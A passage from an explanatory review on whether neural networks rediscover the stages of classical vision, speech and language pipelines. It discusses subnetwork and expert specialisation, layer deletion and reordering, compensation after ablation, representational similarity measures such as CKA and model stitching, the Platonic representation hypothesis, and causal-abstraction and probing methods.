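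In image networks and in a four-layer BERT trained on a similar task about singular and plural words, deleting the subnetwork for one check usually hurt that check more than the other, but the separation was rarely complete. In one task that involved checking both whether shapes touched and how many there were, the check for touching had its own small subnetwork, while the check for number was spread more widely. Pretraining on ordinary text made the separation more consistent in BERT, but pretraining the image networks did not have this effect.

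Learning a mask is itself a kind of training, so it can find a subnetwork that the original training did not create. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on networks with random weights. Three of the vision results did not differ significantly from this control, but the others did, which is reasonable evidence for modules of a kind. However, a network can compute "inside" and "touching" in parallel because neither depends on the other. A parser uses a tagger's output, and these experiments did not test whether a network keeps two steps separate when one depends on the other's result.

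### Specialised neurons and built-in experts

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for modules in two language models from Google, Switch Transformer and T5. Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model. In some of its layers, the part that processes each word separately is divided into smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks one expert for each word or word fragment. T5 has no experts, so the researchers grouped its neurons by how they were related, without changing what the model computes.

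They used 576 small tests in three areas: telling apart two senses of a word, telling true statements from false ones, and doing classification tasks such as judging sentiment. For each test, they picked the 1% of neurons in each layer whose activity best predicted the answer. The table shows the share of groups in which these neurons were concentrated well beyond chance.

| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
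|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, related neurons | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

The contrast with random groups is large for facts and tasks but modest for word senses. The groups also took on their roles early, as their ranking on the tests became largely stable after about 15% of training, compared with 75% for individual neurons.

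The interventions are harder to interpret. Adding noise in T5's last four layers to the 10% of groups that best predicted the answers to several tasks lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model guessing. But accuracy also fell on tasks that weren't used to choose the groups. The groups evidently matter for classification in general, but this doesn't show that each does one job. In Switch Transformer, the researchers prevented the model from using the specialised experts in its last four layers, then trained it further on each task. Its average score was 72.8, compared with 73.2 for the original model and 74.5 when it could use only the specialised experts. Either the specialised experts were not essential or the others learned to replace them.

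Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their three areas overlap inside the models and that transformers may need categories of their own. Researchers studying newer mixture-of-experts models have had the same difficulty. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reviews early multilingual studies that found experts for particular languages. It also reviews later work in which experts serve several unrelated purposes and the router's choices match human subject areas only weakly. By contrast, the survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) cites an analysis of the model OLMoE that reports strong specialisation.

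Part of this disagreement is about what counts as specialisation. An expert that receives most occurrences of the word "def" will look like an expert on Python code, even if its router responds only to that word. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that several studies link routing to word identity and therefore doubt that it reflects subject areas. The paper examines individual neurons instead. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) groups the model's vocabulary by the model's output vectors rather than by human categories, then measures whether each expert receives or promotes words from only a few groups.

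Engineers put the experts side by side in a layer to handle different inputs, whereas a pipeline stage such as a tagger processes every sentence. Even a perfect expert on French or Python therefore wouldn't be a stage. If these models have anything like a stage, a better candidate may be the "standing committee" described in *The Illusion of Specialization*, a set of experts that stays in use whatever the subject.

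### Deleting and reordering layers

A strict pipeline should fail if someone removes a stage or runs the parser before the tagger. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining. The models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original next-word prediction accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The ends of the network were much more sensitive. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

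Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to the 32-layer Llama 2 and the 24-layer BERT, the size in which Tenney and colleagues found their order. They skipped a block of middle layers, reversed it, shuffled it, or ran all its layers in parallel on the same input and averaged the results. Performance mostly declined gradually as the block grew. Shuffling did less damage than reversing, and both did less than skipping, so the layers still contribute something useful in the wrong order. The BERT results are weaker evidence because the standard test, unlike the Llama 2 tests, includes further training, during which the model could have adapted to the changes.

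The residual stream helps to explain this tolerance. If layer 1 runs before layer 2, the result is

x + c₁(x) + c₂(x + c₁(x))

and in the opposite order it is

x + c₂(x) + c₁(x + c₂(x)).

Applying two layers to a value x in either order gives a result close to x + c₁(x) + c₂(x), where c₁ and c₂ are the layers' contributions, if neither contribution depends much on the other. For example, if one layer adds a tenth of the value it receives and the other adds 0.2, the two orders turn 10 into 11.2 and 11.22. But if the second layer had to look up a tag written by the first, running it first would leave it with no tag to find. The results therefore fit iterative inference, in which each layer makes a small improvement to a shared estimate, better than they fit a chain of steps that each need the previous one's output.

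This tolerance depends heavily on the network's design. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites a 2016 study by Veit and colleagues in which image networks that add each layer's output to a running sum kept working after layers were deleted, whereas convolutional networks without this feature did not. The tolerance of language models is therefore weak evidence about whether layers are separable in AlexNet and VGG-16, which lack the running sum.

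The middle layers of a transformer are not interchangeable either. When Sun and colleagues replaced a block of them with copies of the centre layer, performance collapsed faster than with any other change. The order of the layers also mattered more for some tasks than for others. Running layers in parallel did the most harm on mathematical word problems. In one example, Llama 2 set up the right calculation for the price of three sets of clothes but then worked out 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Some of the model's computations thus seem to consist of steps that depend on each other's results. Parsing a sentence with several nested clauses might be another such computation, but general benchmarks would hardly reveal it, because most of their questions don't require it.

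Tolerance of small swaps is also compatible with broad stages that each extend over many layers. Lad and colleagues propose four:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins word fragments and names into units | Early attention goes mostly to nearby words |
| Feature engineering | Builds up information from the context | Probes improve, but the next-word prediction hardly does |
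| Prediction ensembling | Turns this information into candidate words | Neurons that promote particular words appear about halfway |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unwanted candidates | Neurons that suppress words outnumber those that promote them |

They call this a hypothesis and warn that its stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap. The hypothesis gives little support to the BERT pipeline. Tagging, parsing and coreference would all fall within the first two stages, in no specified order, and the last two stages concern choosing the next word, which a classical text analyser doesn't do.

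### Compensation after damage

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that removing one part of a network often changes how the rest behaves, contrary to what all these experiments assume. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They then replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for a different prompt, and measured how much every later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's original answer.

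The change in that score has two parts:

total effect = direct effect + compensation

The direct effect of removing a layer is the loss of what that layer added to the score, with everything else held constant. Compensation is the resulting change in what later layers add. If a layer adds 2 points and its removal leads later layers to add 1.4 points more, the score falls by only 0.6. An experimenter who measures only the 0.6-point drop will greatly underestimate the layer's normal role.

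The figures in this example are close to the real ones, since compensation restored about 70% of the loss at middle layers. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than usual. In other cases, late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less once that score had dropped. Only the first mechanism resembles a backup. The model was trained without dropout, so the compensation can't simply result from training with missing parts.

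Compensation makes it harder to interpret a deletion that does little harm. The missing layer may have been unimportant, or later layers may have made up for its loss, much as later layers of BERT restored part-of-speech information that Elazar and colleagues had removed. The studies that deleted one layer at a time can't distinguish these cases. Skipping a whole block, as Sun and colleagues did, leaves fewer layers to compensate, but it also removes many functions at once. McGrath and colleagues suggest removing several components together to find out whether later layers replace the missing features or only their effect on the answer. For a supposed tagging stage, that would mean removing both the tagger and whatever takes over from it, then checking that the rest of the network still works.

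## Why would different networks arrive at the same intermediate representations?

Image networks of many designs learn edge filters in their first layers, and speech networks trained in quite different ways contain phone-like units. If separately trained networks tend to end up with similar representations, whatever causes this might also have led engineers to similar categories. Researchers have proposed four causes, each leading to a different prediction.

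| Cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Statistics of the data | Networks agree if they learn from the same kind of data, whatever their task |
| Demands of the task | Networks agree if they share a task, and more so if they have to do many things well |
| Architecture | Networks of one design agree even before training, and different designs diverge |
| A preference for simple solutions | Repeated training runs settle on the same solution although many others would work |

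The causes can act together, and few experiments isolate one of them.

### Edge filters without a task

The best evidence for the influence of data is older than deep learning. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for an economical way to describe small patches of natural images. They treated each patch as a weighted sum of patterns:

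I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The patterns φᵢ are the same for every patch, while the coefficients aᵢ change from patch to patch. Their algorithm adjusts both to minimise

E = Σ over x, y of [ I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y) ]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the error in reproducing the patch. The second is a penalty for using many coefficients, where λ sets the penalty's weight and σ is a scaling constant. One version of the penalty is S(x) = log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, the coefficients (1, 0) give a penalty of log 2 = 0.69. The coefficients (0.707, 0.707) have the same sum of squares but give a penalty of 2 × log 1.5 = 0.81, so the penalty favors the first pair. A code with few active coefficients is called sparse.

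Olshausen and Field trained 192 initially random patterns, without labels or a recognition task, on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns had become small, oriented edges and stripes of various sizes, much like Gabor filters.

The edges depended on both the photographs and the algorithm. When the researchers gave the algorithm artificial images made of isolated pixels, it learned isolated pixels, and when they gave it gratings, it learned gratings. A different algorithm, principal component analysis, finds the patterns that account for the most variance, and even on natural scenes these patterns spread over the whole patch. So the explanation requires both natural images and a preference for sparse codes, which is itself a kind of simplicity. It covers only the first step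 of the old vision pipeline, since Olshausen and Field left the later stages of vision as an open problem.

### Centred kernel alignment

To test the other causes, researchers need a measure of how similar two networks are. They can't compare the networks neuron by neuron, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, instead compare how each network relates a set of inputs to one another. Let X be a table of one layer's responses, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for a layer of another network. After shifting every column so that its average is zero, the linear version of centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

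CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either representation leaves it unchanged.

In this invented example, network A has one neuron for the animal and one for its colour, while network B has only an animal neuron.

| Input | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
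| Brown dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black dog | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Brown horse | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Black horse | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Here YᵀX is (4, 0), so the numerator is 16. XᵀX has two 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its Frobenius norm is √32 = 5.66, and YᵀY is 4. The score is 16 / (5.66 × 4) = 0.71. If B also had a colour neuron, the score would be 1, regardless of the order of its neurons.

One fault of CKA is that a few strong directions can dominate the score. In the example, if A's colour neuron responded three times as strongly, ‖XᵀX‖ would rise to 36.2 and the score would fall to 0.11, although both networks would still encode the same facts.

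CKA also makes unrelated wide layers look similar. For two sets of purely random responses to n inputs, with d neurons in each set, CKA is roughly d / (n + d). With 1,000 neurons per set and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.5.

CKA passes a basic test that older measures fail. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design from different random weights, then looked for each layer's closest match in each of the other networks. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the best older measure. So the representations in these networks change in a similar order with depth, though the test doesn't show whether an engineer would recognise that order. The researchers also compared networks trained on two sets of small photographs, one with 10 categories and one with 100. Only the early layers were similar, as one would expect if data shape the early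 layers and the task shapes the late ones.

### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, take the lower layers of network B and the upper layers of network A, freeze both, and train a simple layer to connect them:

stitched network = A's upper layers ∘ stitching layer ∘ B's lower layers

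The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error rate minus A's. If A gets 6% of images wrong and the stitched network gets 8% wrong, the penalty is 2 percentage points. The connecting layer provides the translation a transplanted "parsing layer" would need.

Image networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched with a penalty of at most 3 points. The penalty was at most 5 points when two networks had the same design but only one was trained with labels, while their CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching is the better measure because it ignores features that don't matter for the task. Adding a thousand random neurons to a layer lowers its CKA with other networks, but a stitching layer can learn to ignore them. The penalty was high when the lower layers came from an untrained network, especially when the networks were stitched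 at later layers, so the stitching layer isn't learning the task by itself.

The layer trained to connect two networks may give the right answers even when their representations differ. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, got high accuracy by connecting a late layer of one small network to a much earlier layer of another. They suggest that the connecting layer finds a different input that leads to the same answers, rather than reproducing what the receiving layers normally get. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that training the connection on final outputs can make the test too loose, and that requiring it to match the receiving network's vectors can make the test too strict. A small loss of accuracy when network B's layers feed into network A is therefore good evidence that B's layers contain the information A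 needs, but weaker evidence that the two networks represent it in the same way.

### Features that recur between training runs

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared networks more strictly, unit by unit. They trained four networks with nearly the same design as AlexNet from different random weights, and all four reached 58.7 to 58.8% accuracy. The researchers then paired each unit in one network with a unit in the same layer of another, based on how well their responses to the same images correlated. The table gives the share of units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5.

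| Convolutional layer | Units without a partner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Most first-layer units in one network have counterparts in another, but few fourth-layer units do. Some of the mismatch arises because networks divide the same information differently among their units. In the first layer, a weighted sum of about five units from one network could predict a unit in the other fairly well, and in the second layer two or three units were enough. In layers 3 to 5, even a weighted sum of all the units predicted poorly, for reasons Li and colleagues did not fully understand.

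These results are consistent with the low stitching penalties, because stitching requires only that two layers hold the same useful information, which they can do without having any units in common. But a researcher who finds a "wheel detector" in one network can't assume that the next training run will produce one.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks on three simple tasks and found that representations clustered by architecture even among networks that had learned the same task. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested whether image models with similar representations on one set of images also have similar representations on others. This depended more on the training objective than on architecture or size.

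### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim about convergence, proposing that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one shared statistical model of the world. The name compares pictures and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners see of real things.

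Their argument combines three of the four causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so general-purpose training narrows the choice. If a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it. And training favours simple solutions, so a large network won't use its capacity to build a needlessly elaborate one.

They also give a mathematical account of what networks might converge to. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Such a network learns vectors f for which, up to a constant,

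f(a) · f(b) ≈ log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

If two events would coincide 1% of the time by chance but actually coincide 4% of the time, the right-hand side is log 4 ≈ 1.39. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures coincide as often as the matching descriptions do, so an image network and a text network should learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found roughly this for colours: the layout learned from images was similar to the one learned from text.

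"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" takes its main evidence from Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair, it compares the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. If three of the ten match, the pair scores 0.3, and the scores are averaged over all pairs. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more.

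Huh and colleagues list several limits. The highest agreement between vision and language was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten neighbours matched, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. The one-to-one assumption fails for real data, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Researchers often aim for human-like systems, and that aim could itself produce convergence. A system with a narrow task, such as keeping a car in its lane, may also do better with shortcuts that no other system shares.

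### The hypothesis since 2024

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of the apparent trend came from the measurements. Larger models have wider layers, which inflates CKA. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which is higher by chance when there are more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and repeated the whole procedure many times. If τ is a score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

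corrected = max[ (raw − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ]

The correction turns a raw score of 0.5 with τ = 0.4 into 0.17. Across 204 pairs of models, it lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations are becoming more alike in which items are close together, but not in their overall geometry.

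Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, challenge the neighbour result as well. With only 1,024 items to choose from, the nearest neighbours of a car may just be the few other vehicles in the set. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The strictness of matching ten neighbours out of 15 million doesn't alone explain the drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed well under the same conditions. Agreement between images and text held steady when the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection, so the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend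 partly continues on the measures that Huh and colleagues used.

The latest test partly restores the hypothesis. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that CKA and shared neighbours differ in two ways: CKA covers the whole collection and measures distances, while shared neighbours records only which items are near each other. They therefore computed each model's minimum spanning tree, the construction that Hewitt and Manning used to recover parse trees, and counted the links that two models had in common. This measure covers the whole collection without comparing distances, and it too rose with capability after the correction. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

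As of late 2026, there is good evidence that image and text models increasingly represent the same things as related, at least for broad categories, but little evidence that they share a single representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging to.

Agreement between networks with the same kind of input matters more for rediscovery than agreement between image and text networks, because the parser in a language pipeline never had to match the edge detector in a vision pipeline. Networks with the same kind of input also agree much more strongly than image and text networks do. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ranked the similarity of captions within a category, and the rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families.

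Some of the similarity between networks may have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and concludes that much of the similarity comes from their shared architecture. The exact figures are hard to interpret because of CKA's faults, but they are still a reason not to attribute all similarity to the structure of the world.

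### Equal scores, different generalisations

Networks can also perform the same task equally well but differ in what they have learned. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and two copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average.

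McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs that require attention to grammar. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better copies as using syntactic features and the worse ones as treating a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words.

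All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT, with whatever it had learned about subjects and objects, and the standard training data did not determine whether a copy would rely on that knowledge. Even the best copies were only modestly better than chance. Because the copies shared their pretraining, the experiment doesn't show that separate pretraining runs would represent grammar differently.

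Studies of smaller networks, which McCoy and colleagues summarise, found similar variation when training started from scratch. Noah Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All of them scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but on one set of unfamiliar sequences their accuracy ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks of each of six designs on examples that fitted two different rules. With some designs, every network learned the same rule, while with others, some networks learned one rule and some the other. This suggests that when the data fit more than one rule, sometimes the architecture determines which one a network learns and sometimes chance does. For modular addition, researchers could identify the competing algorithms themselves, the Clock and Pizza methods.

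A preference for simple solutions therefore does not guarantee a single outcome. It probably works best when one solution is much simpler than the rest, and has little effect when two rules are similarly complex.

### From agreement among networks to the engineers' pipeline

Networks could have exactly the same intermediate representations without having rebuilt a pipeline. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 all place numbers on circles, a method that no engineer would have chosen for addition. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that, without a further criterion for what a representation is about, similarity between models may reflect a shared spurious correlation.

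Convergence between networks supports the claim that they rediscover the engineers' categories only if the causes of that convergence also favour those categories. This could be true if engineers and networks were both responding to the same structure in the data. But engineers also worked under constraints that networks don't have, which could have led them to different categories. They needed categories that human annotators could apply consistently, programmers could inspect and the computers of the time could handle.

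One could test whether the old categories explain the similarity between two networks by using a method such as LEACE to remove everything that predicts those categories from both, then measuring how similar the networks remain. If most of the similarity disappeared, and removing the same number of other directions had a much smaller effect, the old categories would account for much of what the networks share.

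The premise is very plausible for edges. Olshausen and Field derived edge patterns from photographs and a general preference for sparse codes, without anyone choosing the patterns. The patterns also resemble the responses of cells in the visual cortex of mammals, and separate training runs agree best on edges. The premise is less secure for the specific form engineers gave edges, such as HOG's evenly spaced directions.

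Phones are a more mixed case. Speakers build all their words from a small stock of sounds, so grouping similar sounds helps a network predict a hidden stretch of speech. But sound alone doesn't determine which sounds belong in the same group. English speakers treat the "p" in "pin" and "spin" as the same sound, although only the first comes with a puff of air, and Thai uses that difference to tell words apart. Engineers' lists of phones vary too. Belinkov and Glass used 60 labels, while Tanibata and colleagues used 38. It is therefore plausible that different networks would arrive at contrasts such as voicing, but doubtful that they would arrive at any exact inventory of phones. HuBERT's clusters fit this quite well, since many of them are smaller than a phone.

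A network that fills gaps in text benefits from knowing which words can occur in the same places. After "the old", for example, a noun is far more likely than a verb. Linguists use much the same test to define parts of speech, so networks and linguists are both likely to find something like nouns and verbs. But the same evidence also supports many other groupings. The names of months, for instance, occur in contexts that most nouns don't, yet a part-of-speech tagger gives them the same label as other names. Filling gaps doesn't favour the 45 or so tags of a standard English tagger over a dozen broad classes or several hundred narrow ones. A network could learn every distinction the tagger makes without ever grouping words at the tagger's level.

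## Are the old pipeline's categories a good guide to reading a network?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what networks compute and why, so the rediscovery debate has practical consequences for them. If networks share the old pipeline's categories, researchers can build on decades of engineering, but if they don't, the categories could keep researchers from noticing what networks do instead. For example, if a probe for part-of-speech tags succeeds on a network that groups words in some other way, a researcher may go on to look for a tagging stage that isn't there.

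### What a template offers

The old pipelines give researchers a list of intermediate results to look for and the links between them. Annotators have already labelled large collections of text, speech and images with these results, so researchers can start testing at once. The hypotheses are also precise. For example, the claim that layer 7 records "Ann" as the subject of "park" is much easier to disprove than the claim that layer 7 captures context.

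A template also helps locate errors. When Llama 3.1 8B named the wrong month, Feucht and colleagues often found the correct numerical total inside the model, which suggested that the final conversion was at fault. They could diagnose this because they had a hypothesis about the steps. Similarly, an engineer could monitor whether a driving network represents the red light ahead, and so recover some of the oversight lost with the old perception stage.

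Diagnosing errors in this way depends on the network using the intermediate result as the template describes. A probe can't show that it does, and probe scores can be a poor guide to the network's behaviour.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a formal test. The researcher writes the template as a small program, guesses where the network stores each variable, and checks whether changing the variable in the program has the same effect as changing that part of the network.

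Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The template first computes S = x + y and then adds z. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain group of neurons, L, stores S. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activity at L. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3), replaces the activity at L with the recorded activity, and reads the output. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. In the template, the same swap gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

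The table compares this prediction with those of some rival hypotheses about L. The last column uses a second recording, from (4, 5, 7).

| What L stores | Output with L from (4, 5, 6) | Output with L from (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

An output of 12 in the first test rules out three of the rivals but not y + z, which also gives 12. One swap is therefore not enough. The full condition is

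N(a, with L from a′) = C(a, with S from a′) for all inputs a and a′

where N is the network's output and C is the template's. If this holds, and a similar condition holds for the place that stores z, the template is a causal abstraction of the network. The network may have many more connections than the template. They just mustn't change the result of any swap.

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to a BERT model that judges how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Their template was the program that had generated the correct answers by comparing matching words, then phrases, then whole sentences. BERT got 88.5% of the test pairs right, compared with 46.3% for a recurrent network.

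They took 1,000 pairs that the network had judged correctly and looked for the largest subset in which every swap agreed with the template. For almost every step of the template, they found a sizeable subset in BERT and a much smaller one in the recurrent network. A single vector in layer 4 best matched the step that compares the two object phrases, such as "bread" and "bread". A probe could read the result of that comparison at nearly every location they tried, but swaps had the expected effect at only a few.

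The researchers had also trained BERT on the relations between the smaller phrases, which gave it labels for the intermediate results, so the result doesn't show rediscovery. It is better evidence that the test works. The fit was also partial, and the researchers chose both the location and the subset to maximize it. The template doesn't describe how BERT handles the remaining pairs.

A later paper, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), extends the test to variables spread over many neurons. The researcher translates the network's activity into new coordinates, makes the swap there, and translates back. The paper also measures partial fit more simply, as the share of swaps in which the network and the template agree. The translation makes the test more widely applicable, but as with probes, if the researcher can search through very complicated translations, a good match may come more from the translation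 than from the network.

### The streetlight risk

Researchers who use the old pipeline's categories can easily test only what someone has already labelled, so they risk missing other things the network has learned.

Suppose a network layer has separate groups for the names of months, people and companies, and nothing that unites them. A researcher trains a probe on the tag "proper noun", which covers all three in her corpus. The probe succeeds by drawing a boundary around all three groups, and she reports that the layer encodes proper nouns. A later review counts her paper among those that found parts of speech in a network, and the next researcher picks the same labels because they worked before. Although each step is reasonable, nobody learns that the layer keeps the three groups separate.

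The usual safeguards wouldn't catch this mistake. The probe would still do better on the real tags than on a control task with random tags, because the information is there. Erasing "proper noun" might also appear to confirm the category, since it would damage all three groups and so change the network's predictions. The researcher would have to test a rival set of categories, and she may have no labels for one. Schut and colleagues found chess concepts that were new to grandmasters only by searching without a list of human concepts.

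Niu and colleagues similarly criticize the two best-known studies of the BERT pipeline, calling their methods "observational confirmations of what they sought to find". This is a little harsh, since Tenney and colleagues reported that two of their eight tasks had no clear location in the network. But all eight tasks came from existing human annotation, so the results could not have shown a category that BERT had learned but the annotation lacked.

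### Rival annotation schemes and an idealised pipeline

The classical pipeline's categories are also not fully settled. Linguists disagree about how to draw the tree for "Ann will park her car". One scheme, Universal Dependencies, treats "park" as the root and attaches "will" to it. Another, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, treats "will" as the root and attaches both "Ann" and "park" to it. "Ann" and "car" are two links apart in the first tree and three in the second, so a probe for tree distance would have to find different geometry in the same vectors depending on the scheme.

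Kulmizev and colleagues tested both schemes on BERT and ELMo models for 13 languages in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020). The probes generally recovered trees from the first scheme better, though the difference varied between languages and layers. This preference also correlated with differences in tree shape, so it may partly reflect that some trees are easier for a probe to recover. *Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) reports a similar problem with semantic roles, citing Kuznetsov and Gurevych's finding that the choice of role scheme meaningfully affects probing results.

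The strict order of the stages has a disputed history too. Niu and colleagues call it naive to think that language processing ever had one classical pipeline. In their account, the pioneers of machine translation discussed separate stages for words, syntax and meaning, but wanted each stage to pass on as much ambiguity as possible. The strict version arose in the late 1970s and early 1980s, influenced by classical logic and by psychological theories that divided the mind into modules. Its users almost immediately added the caveat that it was a convenient abstraction, and psycholinguists described human language processing as incremental and flexible.

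Some software, such as CoreNLP, did have separate stages. But if good engineers avoided committing early to one analysis, BERT's late revision of its analysis of "toronto" departs less from the old practice than it first seemed to. This helps the case that BERT rebuilt a pipeline, but it also makes that claim harder to test, because a pipeline whose stages may overlap, pass on alternatives and revise one another is compatible with many more findings than a strict one.

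### Letting categories emerge

Michael and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the original BERT pipeline paper, looked for categories without supplying them. Their probe receives only yes-or-no labels, such as whether a phrase is a named entity. Inside the probe, however, are 32 unnamed classes. If sᵢ is the score that a phrase gets for class i, the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ))

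With three classes and scores of 2, −1 and −1, the sum is 7.39 + 0.37 + 0.37 = 8.13, and P is 8.13 / 9.13 = 0.89. Scores of −1, 2 and −1 give the same probability but put the phrase in the second class instead of the first. The training labels don't favour either class, so how phrases divide among the classes depends largely on the network's vectors. To stop the probe from putting every phrase in one class, the researchers also rewarded it for using many classes and for assigning each phrase clearly to one. In a trial on named entities, these rewards lowered its yes-or-no accuracy from 96% to 88%.

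They then compared the classes with human labels. The score below is high if phrases with the same label fall into few classes and those classes contain few other phrases.

| Human label | BERT (24 layers) | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

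This probe never received the labels, so its results are stronger evidence for the categories at the top of the table than an ordinary probe could give. ELMo has something close to the human category of a person, while BERT tends to group people with places and nationalities. Both models scored 0.50 over all entity labels. An ordinary probe trained on the labels scored 0.87 on BERT, so much of its success must come from those labels rather than from the most prominent divisions in the vectors.

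Some of the classes matched no human label. The annotators had separated cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinal ones ("third"), but both models grouped small cardinals with ordinals and kept separate the numbers from about seven upwards. Both models also divided semantic roles more finely than the annotators, whose labels amounted to about 9 equally common classes, compared with 19 for BERT and 22 for ELMo. The extra classes may well be meaningful, since the scheme's main role labels vary in meaning from verb to verb, and other schemes divide them further.

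The method can't show that a category is missing. Michael and colleagues describe it as specific but low in power, and a different probe or a different way of splitting words might produce different classes. The method also still depends partly on the old pipeline, because its yes-or-no question ("Is this an entity?") comes from one of the pipeline's stages.

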